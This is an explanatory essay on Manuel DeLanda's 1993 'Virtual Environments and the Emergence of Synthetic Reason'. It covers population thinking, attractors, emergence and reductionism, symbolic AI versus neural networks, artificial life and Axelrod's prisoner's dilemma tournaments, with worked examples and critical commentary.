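# Manuel DeLanda's essay "Virtual Environments and the Emergence of Synthetic Reason" (1993)

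## The essay and its case for learning by building

"Virtual Environments and the Emergence of Synthetic Reason" is a 1993 essay by Manuel DeLanda, an artist and philosopher who then spelled his name De Landa. He argues that computer simulations can produce new knowledge once researchers give up certain old ideas about essences, stability and symbols. His examples come from biology, chemistry, artificial intelligence, linguistics and economics.

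DeLanda worked outside academia at the time. According to *De Landa Destratified* (1992), an interview by the critic Erik Davis in *Mondo 2000*, he had left Mexico City for New York in the mid-1970s, studied art, made underground films and written 3D software, and was earning his living by modelling on graphics programs. His first book, *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, came out in 1991.

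The essay grew out of a four-page paper, De Landa (1992), *Virtual environments as intuition synthesisers*, published in the catalogue of a symposium on electronic art in Sydney, where DeLanda gave a keynote lecture in November 1992. Tyler notes in *Manuel Delanda Annotated Bibliography* that DeLanda revised and expanded the paper for the Fall 1993 issue of the *South Atlantic Quarterly* (volume 92, number 4). The cultural critic Mark Dery edited that issue, and Duke University Press published an enlarged version as a book, Dery (1994), *Flame Wars*, whose other contributors wrote about hackers, technopagans and online sex. On 8 May 1994 DeLanda gave a plenary talk at the Virtual Futures conference at the University of Warwick. The programme in Stivale (1994), *Charles J. Stivale's Synopsis of VF 1994*, lists a talk the same afternoon by the mathematician Ian Stewart, whose book on chaos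 DeLanda cites. The conference's organisers, Broadhurst Dixon and Cassidy (1998), reprinted the essay in *Virtual Futures*, published by Routledge.

### What the title means

DeLanda uses "virtual environment" to mean any computer simulation in which researchers build an artificial world and test hypotheses, whether or not it involves a headset display. He traces the practice to Stanislaw Ulam and other weapons scientists at Los Alamos, who saw its potential at the end of the Second World War. Physicists benefited first because they had already put most of their knowledge into mathematical form. Psychologists and biologists followed, and DeLanda expected economists and linguists to come next. He thought these disciplines would often have to change their assumptions, not just translate them into mathematics, and most of the essay is about which assumptions had to change.

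"Synthetic reason" is harder to define, since DeLanda uses the phrase only in the title. The best clue is probably his contrast between analysis, by which he means studying a system by taking it apart, and synthesis, which means putting many simple parts together, letting them interact and watching what they do. He also writes of simulations that "synthesize intuitions" in the person who runs them. On that reading, synthetic reason is a way of learning by building. In *The Plane of Obscurity*, the philosopher Hui (2011) similarly explains the phrase as reason that does not reduce to deduction from principles. The title probably also refers to artificial reasoning, since a good part of the essay concerns neural networks.

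### Zebras and peacocks

DeLanda writes that for two thousand years naturalists saw each zebra as an imperfect copy of one ideal zebra. They considered the essence (stripes, hooves and so on) real and the differences between animals accidental. Biologists gave up this view in the 1930s, after combining Darwin's natural selection with Mendel's genetics, and population thinking replaced it. Stripes and running speed arose along different lineages, under different pressures, and might never have occurred together in one animal if history had gone differently. Population thinking therefore treats variation among individuals as real and the typical zebra as only an average.

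Population thinking changes how a programmer writes a simulation. Selection can act only on differences, so the programmer has to write a population of zebras that vary instead of a single ideal zebra. Near the end of the essay, DeLanda goes further and says that population thinking seems to have rid philosophy of essences once and for all. That conclusion is too broad, because any atom with 79 protons is gold, whatever its history, and the argument about zebras doesn't apply to types of that sort.

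DeLanda uses the term "searching device" for any source of variation combined with any selection pressure. The device tries out combinations of traits over many generations, without foresight, and keeps the more or less stable ones. The definition is not limited to living things, and DeLanda's first non-biological example is the genetic algorithm, a method for breeding computer programs.

Such a search need not have a unique answer. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if no mutant strategy can invade a population that has adopted it, and DeLanda pictures the best available solution as a peak in a landscape, with selection pushing a population up to it and holding it there. He then gives a reason to doubt this picture. Vivid feathers attract both peahens and predators, so the peacock's plumage is more likely to be a compromise than an optimum, and several compromises may be possible.

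The peacock example does not quite support the conclusion that there can be several stable answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a male with plumage of brightness *b* (between 0 and 1) attracts mates in proportion to *b* and survives with probability 1 − *b*. His expected number of offspring then varies as *b*(1 − *b*), which has a single peak at *b* = ½, so there is exactly one best brightness. For several stable answers, the landscape needs several peaks, so that a population on a low one cannot reach a higher one without first becoming less fit. DeLanda does cite the biologist Stuart Kauffman's work on "rugged" landscapes of this kind, which supports the claim.

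### Attractors and bifurcations

If optimality does not explain why populations hold steady, a different account of stability is needed. DeLanda traces the old one to nineteenth-century thermodynamics, which dealt with closed systems. A closed system runs down until all its useful energy has turned into heat, and then it stays in that one final state. The chemist Ilya Prigogine and others studied systems through which matter and energy keep flowing, and these can settle down in many more ways. An attractor is a state, or pattern of states, toward which a system settles. It may be a fixed point, a cycle or a chaotic set. A bifurcation is a critical point at which one set of attractors changes into another.

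DeLanda gives no equations. A standard textbook example, added here, makes the terms concrete. Let *x* be the size of an insect population this year, as a fraction of the largest size possible, and let next year's size be

x' = rx(1 − x),

where *r* is a growth rate. The factor (1 − *x*) stands for crowding. This is the logistic map, and its long-run behaviour depends on *r*.

- At *r* = 2.5, a population that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.4, then to 0.6, and stays there. One that starts at 0.9 also ends up at 0.6, after some wobbling. The attractor is a fixed point.
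- At *r* = 3.2 the population alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799. The attractor is a cycle of two years.
- At *r* = 3.9 a start at 0.2 gives 0.624, 0.915, 0.303, 0.824, 0.566, 0.958 and so on, with no repeating pattern. The attractor is chaotic.

The map has a fixed point at 1 − 1/*r*, which stops attracting nearby values at the first bifurcation, *r* = 3. Each year multiplies a small departure from this point by 2 − *r*. At *r* = 2.5 that factor is −0.5, so departures halve each year and die out. At *r* = 3.2 it is −1.2, so departures grow, although the fixed point (now 0.6875) still exists.

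The chaotic case fits DeLanda's description of chaos as stable and yet variable. Once the population has settled into its long-run behaviour, it stays between about 0.095 and 0.975, but two populations that start a millionth apart will have unrelated sizes after about thirty years. The map is a poor illustration of DeLanda's claim that attractors "come in bunches", because at each of these three growth rates nearly every starting point leads to the same attractor. A light switch is a better example, since it has two resting positions and a push moves it from one to the other.

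DeLanda applies this to determinism. A system on an attractor has to behave in a certain way, but a shock can knock it onto another attractor, and near a bifurcation a tiny fluctuation can decide which pattern comes next. If the population is a human society, the fluctuation could be one person, which he says would seem to leave us "a modicum of free will". He admits that the same argument can count against free will if the population is one of neurons, because a micro-event in the brain may then determine what the person does. One could also object that sensitivity to small causes makes a system hard to predict but doesn't give it a choice. The logistic map, for example, is as fully determined at *r* = 3.9 as at *r* = 2.5.

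### Why build?

DeLanda next says that any population stabilised by attractors will have emergent properties, meaning properties of the whole that its members do not show in isolation. In certain chemical reactions, billions of molecules begin to pulse in step, and the mixture becomes a "chemical clock". Termites together become a nest-building machine, though none of them has a plan of the nest. The year before, DeLanda had told Mondo 2000 that the chemist who first saw such chemical oscillations, in the 1950s, could not get the work published because it seemed so strange that order could arise from matter unaided.

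This also changes what DeLanda means by search. Evolution searches a space of possibilities that attractors and bifurcations have already structured, and a searching device moves from one stable state to the next. It might, for instance, find a chemical clock by chance, and thereby a primitive metabolism.

The essay links attractors to emergence too loosely. If a hundred pendulum clocks stood in separate rooms, an attractor would keep each one swinging at its own steady rate, but the collection would have no property worth calling emergent, because the clocks don't interact as the molecules and termites do. DeLanda could add interaction as a condition without assuming anything new, since his next step already relies on it.

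The rest of the essay depends on that step. If a property exists only because the parts interact, a researcher who separates the parts will lose it. A termite alone in a dish builds no nest. So researchers must work bottom-up, specifying only the parts and their local rules, and see whether the property of the whole appears. Working top-down would mean writing the nest into the program. DeLanda quotes Christopher Langton, a founder of artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in simulated populations), who contrasts biology's traditional route from the organism down to the molecule with his own route up from simple parts. In the essay, such an experiment counts as a success if something appears that its designer had not thought of.

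Surprise is an unreliable test of emergence, though. Christen and Franklin, in *The Concept of Emergence in Complexity Science*, recall that the hairs on Langton's neck stood up as he watched patterns unfold on his screen. They accept that such feelings can point to something worth studying but treat them as facts about the observer's psychology, and a definition of emergence should not depend on them.

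Studying a system without taking it apart also does not require building it in a computer. Entomologists can watch termites together in a nest, measure how they respond to one another, and write the responses into equations, which can sometimes be solved without simulation. For the logistic map at *r* = 2.5, algebra immediately gives the steady population, 0.6. At *r* = 3.9, the only practical way to find the population in year fifty is to calculate it year by year. DeLanda's case for building is strong for systems of this second kind. He says in passing that synthesis should complement analysis, and that weaker wording is better. A successful simulation shows that certain rules are enough to produce a nest, but researchers still have to study termites to find out whether they follow those rules.

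### Does emergence end reductionism?

DeLanda defines reductionism as the view that all phenomena can in principle be reduced to those of physics. He thinks emergent properties seem to refute this view, because every level of complexity will have properties that can't be reduced to the levels below. They are irreducible because they disappear when one considers the lower-level things without their interactions.

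A reductionist can reply that a lower-level description need not leave out the interactions between parts. A physicist who describes a gas includes the forces between its molecules, and a lower-level account of a termite nest would include what each termite does when it meets another's work. The emergent properties vanish only from an incomplete description. If two systems with exactly the same parts in exactly the same relations can never differ as wholes, then each lower-level state fixes one higher-level state, and the higher-level property is a mathematical function of the lower-level one, as Cosma Shalizi shows in the notebook *Emergent Properties*. DeLanda's argument includes no reason to think that this condition fails for termites or molecules.

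DeLanda's own method makes irreducibility harder to defend. In a bottom-up simulation, the programmer specifies only local rules. If a global pattern then appears, those rules were sufficient to produce it, and running the program has derived the whole from its parts.

Whether DeLanda's argument defeats reductionism depends on which kind is meant. Christen and Franklin distinguish three. Epistemic reductionism holds that knowledge of the higher level can be deduced from knowledge of the lower. Methodological reductionism holds that scientists should use the lower level's methods to explain the higher. Explanatory reductionism holds that every higher-level phenomenon has a lower-level mechanism that explains it. DeLanda's argument counts against insisting on studying parts one at a time, but not against explanatory reductionism. Christen and Franklin, who also surveyed people at the Santa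 Fe Institute, a centre for complexity research, conclude that emergence as complexity scientists use the word is consistent with most forms of reductionism.

Part of DeLanda's claim still holds, in the form of what the philosopher Mark Bedau calls weak emergence. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) describes this "innocent" kind of emergence as commonplace in connectionism, nonlinear dynamics and artificial life, the fields DeLanda had drawn on. A property of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the states of the parts but can be derived from them only by simulation. The need to build that DeLanda argued for therefore remains even if, as reductionists hold, the property can be derived from the parts.

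The lack of a shortcut for predicting a system's behavior could be a fact about the world or only about our limited mathematics. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that this lack is not sufficient for weak emergence. The states of the whole must also be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a full list can capture them, as it can for a regular pattern but not for noise. With this condition added, Berenstain holds, weak emergence is a feature of the systems themselves. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, defends a certain independence for higher-level explanations. This seems the most promising line for DeLanda too, since the switch from a steady state to a two-step cycle occurs in both electrical circuits and models of insect populations, and an explanation of it need not mention electrons or insects. But that argument is about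 which explanations are useful, and a reductionist could accept it without much difficulty.

### The book of 2011

DeLanda returned to the subject in *Philosophy and Simulation*, whose subtitle, *The Emergence of Synthetic Reason*, repeats half the essay's title. In the book's introduction, which appeared online ahead of publication, DeLanda (2010), *Emergence*, takes a more careful position. His example is water, which puts out a fire even though hydrogen and oxygen both feed one. He argues that to explain an emergent property is to find the mechanism by which the interactions of the parts produce it, and that explaining the property does not explain it away. He therefore rejects the view of early twentieth-century philosophers that such novelties had no explanation and had to be accepted as brute facts. Simulations serve as laboratories for this work because different scientists can run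 the same one and probe what emerges.

That comes close to what the explanatory reductionist demands. Yet DeLanda still calls emergent wholes "objectively irreducible". He seems to mean that they have capacities and tendencies of their own. A knife can cut, though none of its atoms can, and it has this capacity even if it never cuts anything. It also melts at a certain temperature, though a single atom is neither solid nor liquid. Such facts define a space of possibilities for the knife. DeLanda thinks the structure of that space, a more general version of the attractors in his 1993 essay, explains as much as the mechanism does.

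It is doubtful that DeLanda can have both the mechanism and the irreducibility. The philosopher David Roden raised one difficulty in *Flat Ontology II* (2011), written as DeLanda's book came out. DeLanda holds that the parts of a whole are separable, meaning they can leave it and play other roles elsewhere. Roden suspects that real emergence may require denying that the parts are separable.

Neumann, reviewing the book for the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, enjoyed its examples, which range from thunderstorms to the building of the pyramids, and praised the way it combines simulations with equations. He objected that DeLanda treats simulations as laboratories without addressing the dispute among philosophers over whether they are, and that many of the models date from the mid-1990s. DeLanda also leaves out the recent literature on emergence, including the work of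 Jaegwon Kim, and Neumann wanted to see it discussed before he made up his mind about the central claim. Kim is the most serious omission, because he asked what a whole's emergent properties can cause that its interacting parts have not already caused, and DeLanda needs to answer that question to defend his claim that wholes are irreducible.

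## Symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life

DeLanda's preference for working bottom-up met the most resistance in artificial intelligence. He describes three ways to get intelligent behaviour from a computer. A programmer can write rules, a trainer can adjust the connections in a network, or a population of simulated creatures can evolve. The philosopher Andy Clark divided the field in much the same way in a 1996 textbook, according to *Between the Booms*, a column in Communications of the ACM.

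### Rules written by hand

Symbolic AI starts from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. A chess programmer, for example, writes a symbol for each piece, rules for the legal moves and a procedure for comparing positions. DeLanda recounts that when logic alone did not produce intelligent enough behaviour, researchers collected rules of thumb and tricks of the trade from human experts and wrote those in as well. He is describing expert systems, though he doesn't use the name. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) defines them as a base of knowledge about some domain plus techniques for drawing inferences from it. A hypothetical medical system might contain the rules "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis" and "if you suspect meningitis, order a lumbar puncture". Given the two symptoms, the program applies the first rule, adds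 the conclusion to its facts, and can then apply the second.

DeLanda credits symbolic AI with successes in chess and theorem proving, skills he notes evolved late. It failed at older skills such as recognising a face or controlling movement. He thinks this is because researchers started with the behaviour of whole brains rather than "the social behavior of neurons". A simpler explanation is that symbolic AI needs stated rules, and people can state the rules of chess but not how they recognise a face.

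Expert systems fell out of fashion when the AI boom of the 1980s collapsed, but companies kept using the idea. Vendors renamed it "business logic" in the 1990s, according to Communications of the ACM.

### Knowledge in the connections

A connectionist network consists of many simple units, each of which has only a level of activation. The units excite or inhibit one another through connections of varying strength, or weight. The network stores what it has learned in the pattern and strengths of these connections, not in symbols programmed into the machine. DeLanda says any rule-following that appears is emergent. The 1998 reprint calls the revival of this approach in the 1980s a rebirth of the "symbolic design philosophy". This must be a slip for "synthetic", since the sentence contrasts the revival with symbolic AI.

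The simplest network he mentions is a pattern associator, which learns to answer one pattern with another. He gives no worked example, so here is a small one. Suppose the input (1, −1, 1) should produce the output (1, −1). There are three input units and two output units, which makes six connections. Set each weight to the desired output times the input, divided by 3:

- first output unit: 1/3, −1/3, 1/3
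- second output unit: −1/3, 1/3, −1/3

Each output unit multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds the results. The original input gives 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second, as required. If the last element is flipped, making the input (1, −1, −1), the sums become 1/3 and −1/3. They are weaker, but their signs still give the right output because the two correct inputs outweigh the wrong one. If two of the three inputs were wrong, the output would reverse.

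The same six connections can also hold a second pair, in which (1, 1, 1) produces (1, 1). We work out its weights in the same way and add them to the old ones. The first output unit now has weights 2/3, 0, 2/3 and the second has 0, 2/3, 0. The first input gives (4/3, −2/3) and the second gives (4/3, 2/3), so all the signs are correct, although no weight belongs to one pair alone. But the damaged input (1, −1, −1) now gives (0, −2/3), so the first output has no sign. DeLanda's claim that networks are resilient against damage while symbolic programs are brittle is fair for a network with spare capacity, but much less so for one with little to spare.

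Networks of this kind cannot perform some tasks. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should fire only when exactly one of them is on. It fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ exceeds a threshold *θ*. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so *θ* ≥ 0. It must fire for each input alone, so *w*₁ > *θ* and *w*₂ > *θ*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ* ≥ *θ*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

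A hidden unit, which sits between input and output, solves the problem if it fires (*h* = 1) when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5 and the output unit fires when *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*h* > 0.5. With one input on, the second sum is 1 and the output unit fires. With both on, the hidden unit subtracts 2, so the sum is 0 and the output unit does not fire.

DeLanda writes that in larger networks, hidden units come to respond to "microfeatures" of the input that are often not obvious to the trainer, and that the network can then recognise new patterns that only vaguely resemble the old ones. He does not explain how hidden units get their weights, which was the hard part because an error at the output does not show which of the earlier connections caused it. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented in *Nature* in 1986, works backwards from the error to calculate how much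 a small change in each weight would alter it. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats.

DeLanda's account makes connectionism fit his larger theory somewhat better than it does. He says that the units reach a solution by settling into an equilibrium, which would make every answer an attractor. This is true of networks with feedback loops, but the small networks described above compute their output in a single pass, without settling. Training is also partly top-down, because the trainer specifies the behaviour of the whole network by supplying the desired outputs, and leaves only the inner workings to the training procedure.

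### Breeding programs

Artificial life comes closer to the bottom-up ideal, because in Langton's scheme no global controller directs the parts. In the typical experiment DeLanda describes, the designer gives a simplified animal the equivalent of genes, which the animal uses to build its offspring and passes on to them. The copying is imperfect, so the offspring vary. The designer then releases a population of these animals, applies selection pressures and watches what evolves.

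John Holland's genetic algorithm uses the same ingredients for a different purpose. A population of programs reproduces with variation, and a test after each generation selects those closest to the desired performance. For example, a programmer could breed a program that sorts lists by running every candidate on some test lists and letting the best sorters have the most offspring. DeLanda compares this to the breeding of domestic animals, in which the breeder decides what counts as fit, while in artificial life, as in the wild, whatever survives is fit.

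The distinction is real but a matter of degree. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s, self-copying programs competed for processor time and storage. Ray set them no task, but he built the environment in which they competed, and a different scarce resource would have favoured different programs.

DeLanda also says the genetic algorithm can home in on "the best solutions" to a programming task. This is hard to reconcile with his own doubts about adaptive peaks in biology. Communications of the ACM describes the algorithm as a form of hill climbing, so it too can get stuck on a low peak.

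### The contest for funds

DeLanda covers the history of the rivalry in two sentences. He writes that there were "a few attempts" at bottom-up modelling in the 1960s, such as the perceptron, and that the defenders of symbolic AI then "practically killed their rivals in the battle for government research funds". Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, invented the perceptron. In the best-known version, from the late 1950s, a 400-pixel camera fed a single layer of adjustable weights that drove eight outputs.

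Some of the evidence for DeLanda's version comes from the side that won. Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, including Marvin Minsky, who with Seymour Papert wrote *Perceptrons* (1969), a mathematical study of what simple neural networks cannot do. Minsky recalled that neural network researchers had been "trying to get money to build bigger machines" and did not seem to be getting anywhere. Papert admitted in 1988 that the book was partly motivated by a belief that connectionism was wasting funds. Funding was certainly unequal. An official at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, put its grants at $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, which backed symbolic AI, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions.

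But another reason the rivals were in serious trouble was that they could not train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Rosenblatt listed this as an unsolved problem in 1962. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford worked on it for years and, Widrow told Olazaran, "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". The group turned to adaptive filters in the mid-1960s, and another group at the Stanford Research Institute moved to robotics. Rosenblatt was short of money well before 1969, and his sponsors doubted that a bigger machine would achieve much. He had also been unable to get a security clearance because he was involved in the peace movement during the Korean War.

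The book's date does not settle the matter, since Minsky had been making many of the same arguments in public since the late 1950s. Olazaran argues that nothing in the mathematics of single-layer machines justified giving up on networks as a whole, and in a later article in *Social Studies of Science* traces the official verdict to the growing institutional power of symbolic AI. This seems to explain the verdict, but not why Widrow's group failed to train the deeper networks it wanted to train. "Killed" is therefore too strong. Symbolic AI took money and prestige from a competitor that was already stuck, and the lack of money then made it harder for that competitor to solve its problems.

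"A few attempts" is also an understatement, since Minsky and Papert thought that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with the perceptron. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Stephen Grossberg in the United States also kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. DeLanda's two sentences are a short version of the standard history. Papert complained in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on The Daily Papert, that this history had become a romance with "fairytale resonances" about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial.

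### Rule-following without rules

DeLanda believed that connectionism had explained how a system with "no explicit rules or symbols whatsoever" could come to follow rules. The best-known objection had appeared five years earlier, in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observe that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property they call systematicity. It is easy to explain on the symbolic view, because both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. In a network, a connection from one unit to another means only that the first affects the second. Nothing in the architecture prevents a network from handling one sentence and not the other, yet no human mind has gaps of that kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that a network could implement a symbol system, as a brain might, but they deny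 that networks replace symbols in an account of thought.

The dispute continues. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern networks combine ideas much as people do. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in their training data. People are not perfectly systematic either. Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap between networks and humans, but one that is smaller than ever. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), by contrast, is subtitled *Still No Human-like Systematic Compositionality in Neural Networks*.

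*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) reports the most detailed test. It examines a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as an answer to the challenge. Lake and Baroni trained the network on many small invented languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". After seeing a few examples in a new language, the network has to interpret an unfamiliar string. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave it 100 random strings and tried each with every pairing of words and colours. It got 51 of them right in every case and 25 wrong in every case. It could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, the range used in training, but not one or nine times.

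These striking failures come from one small network, so they do not show that large language models fail in the same way. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but that score does not show how well 2026 models would do.

Goodale and Mascarenhas have a second argument, which would hold even if test scores improved. Suppose a language had only four sentences: *a* sees *a*, *a* sees *b*, *b* sees *a* and *b* sees *b*. A machine that stored the four as a plain list would behave perfectly. But the list would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences rather than just three, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained.

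DeLanda's claim is partly right. Networks do follow rules that nobody wrote into them, and they do it far better than anyone could have shown in 1993, but he was too quick to say that connectionism had made this intelligible. Griffiths and colleagues also point out that the networks that do best have trained on material that symbolic systems generated, including human language and computer code. This complicates DeLanda's claim in a way he did not foresee, because the rules were already present in the training data.

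### What a network's states are about

For DeLanda, the main advantage of neural networks is that they can have "a degree of 'intentionality'". Philosophers use this term for the way a belief or desire is about something outside the mind. He says a symbolic program deals only in relations between symbols, and its designers must later try to reconnect it to the world. For networks, he relies on a passage by William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, who reason that the states of hidden units are the system's own learned response to its inputs, and so would be about things in the environment if the system were connected to it "via sensory-motor organs".

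That "if" is a large assumption, and DeLanda drops it when he speaks for himself. The pattern associator above shows why it matters. Its input (1, −1, 1) could encode the markings of a bird or the movements of three share prices with the same weights, so nothing inside the network determines which it represents. This is the symbol-grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad formulated in 1990. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the problem of how a system that processes symbols by formal rules can connect them to the things they stand for. The paper counts statistical rules as formal, so using a neural network does not by itself solve the problem.

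Symbolic systems can also have sensors and motors. Shakey, a robot of the 1960s, used symbolic methods to turn its sensor readings into a model of the room, plan a route and move. A physical connection to the world is therefore not enough to distinguish networks from symbolic AI. DeLanda would have done better to emphasise the part of Bechtel and Abrahamsen's argument that does favour networks, which is that they learn. A network's internal states adapt to its surroundings without a programmer assigning their meanings.

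Language models have made the question practical, because many of them learned from text alone yet seem to talk about the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out three replies to those who deny that they can. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that reference can be inherited. People today can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that uses his name, and a model trained on that community's writing may do the same. Ellie Pavlick thinks researchers should settle the matter by studying the models' internal representations. In a 2022 survey, about half of the specialists agreed that a model trained only on text could in some non-trivial sense understand language.

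The idea of inherited reference has drawn the most specific criticism. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) appeals to the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that a speaker borrows a name's reference only by intending to use the name as others do. If a language model has no intentions, it cannot borrow reference. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* takes a middle position, that the models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because they draw on text whose human authors had already grounded their words.

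Adding cameras and other sensors might meet Bechtel and Abrahamsen's condition, although *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that such a model would still have only "mediated access" to the world. This objection is not strong by itself, because human eyes and nerves also mediate. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the more useful point that referring to things and having sensory contact with them are separate kinds of grounding, and that people often have the first without the second.

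None of this quite supports DeLanda's case, which requires intentionality to come from the way networks learn. If a model's words refer because a human community already used them, it is hard to see why the name "Peano" printed by an old-fashioned symbolic program would not refer too. Intentionality may still come from the way networks learn, but the passage he quotes does not establish that.

### Networks and evolution since 1993

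DeLanda hoped that connectionism and artificial life would be combined. Simulated creatures had so far behaved like ants or termites, he wrote, and with neural networks for brains they might behave more flexibly, like birds. Evolution could in turn search "the space of possible network designs". He believed that the genetic algorithm had so far been used to breed only symbolic designs, but Geoffrey Miller, Peter Todd and Shailesh Hegde had used one to design neural networks in 1989.

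DeLanda was right to back trained neural networks. After a long period on the margins, they came to dominate the field in the 2010s and still do in 2026. Artificial life faded as a unifying discipline, although Communications of the ACM notes that the simulation of biological processes continued under the name "systems biology".

Simulated evolution has played a much smaller part in AI than DeLanda expected. Engineers train nearly all large neural networks by gradient descent, mostly because it needs far less computation. A genetic algorithm makes random changes and tests whether they help, while backpropagation calculates in a single backward pass which way every weight should move. The difference may not matter with a few dozen weights, but modern networks can have billions or even trillions, and training them through random changes would take far too long.

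Symbolic methods have also lasted better than the essay suggests they would. In 2026, neural networks found several mathematical proofs that were verified with Lean, a proof-checking language that accepts a proof only if each step follows from explicit rules. Theorem proving, one of DeLanda's two examples of symbolic success, now combines neural and symbolic methods.

DeLanda wanted evolution to design neural networks. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which reverses this arrangement by using neural networks (language models) to evolve ordinary symbolic code. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the better versions become the parents of the next round. Among other results, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.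 Because the user writes the test, by DeLanda's distinction this is animal breeding rather than artificial life.

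## Simulated societies: cooperation, language and the economy

By 1993 political scientists had used virtual environments to study cooperation, and economists had begun to use them too. DeLanda thought linguists' assumptions still held them back.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two selfish players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

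DeLanda gives bank runs as a real example, because depositors ruin a bank by rushing to withdraw savings that would have been safe if everyone had left them there. A bank run isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma, since a depositor gains nothing by withdrawing if all the others leave their money in. Depositors withdraw because they fear what others will do, not because they are tempted to cheat them.

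His other example, from Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), fits better. Two traders never meet but leave bags of goods for each other in a forest. Either could cheat by leaving an empty bag, but if they trade every month for years, a trader who cheats now may lose many full bags later. This repeated version is the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

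In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to send him programs for playing the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. He received fourteen and added one that chose at random. Every program played 200 rounds with each of the others and with a copy of itself. The winner was Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It averaged 504 points a match; unbroken cooperation would have earned 600. Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported that Tit for Tat also won a second tournament, whose 62 entrants could draw on the results of the first.

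In a small example, two Tit for Tat players and two players who always defect each play ten rounds against each of the other three. Against a defector, Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and defects in the other nine, so it scores 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 and the defector scores 5 + 9 × 1 = 14.

| Player | Against a Tit for Tat | Against a defector | Total for three matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 | 48 |
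| Defector | 14 | 10 | 38 |

Tit for Tat wins no matches here. It draws one and loses two, but still finishes ten points ahead because the draw earns it 30 points. DeLanda correctly explains that the total amount of trade mattered, not the number of partners beaten.

The result depends on the length of the matches and the mix of players. In matches of *n* rounds, each Tit for Tat player totals 5*n* − 2 points and each defector 3*n* + 8. They tie at 23 points when *n* = 5, and the defectors win in shorter matches. A single Tit for Tat player among three defectors also loses, 27 points to 34 over ten rounds, because it has no one to cooperate with.

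### Were the entrants betrayers?

DeLanda uses the tournaments to show that a simulation can overturn an entrenched idea. He says that decades of analysis had convinced academics that "good guys finish last", and that most of the programs Axelrod first received were therefore "betrayers". The second claim is wrong by Axelrod's measure, which counted a program as "nice" if it was never the first to defect. Eight of the fourteen entries were nice, and they took the top eight places.

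Axelrod's conclusion that the experts had been too competitive and not forgiving enough partly supports DeLanda's version. Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman, in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), likewise judge from the program descriptions that most entrants were trying to win individual matches. But a program can be competitive without being a betrayer. One of the eight nice programs cooperated until the other player defected once, then defected for the rest of the match.

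The old idea also probably did not block analysis of the repeated game. Game theorists had known since the 1950s that cooperation can be an equilibrium when a game goes on indefinitely, and Anatol Rapoport had discussed Tit for Tat in a 1965 book. But theory did imply defection in a game of known length. If there are 200 rounds, nobody can retaliate after the last one, so both players should defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 199, and the same reasoning runs back to the start. The first tournament had this form, and nice programs won it anyway. This is probably the best evidence for DeLanda's view that the simulation supplied an intuition that analysis had not.

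### How far the result extends

Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, Tit for Two Tats, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th. That tournament included programs that probed for easy-going partners and exploited them. Hofstadter concluded that no strategy is best in every environment.

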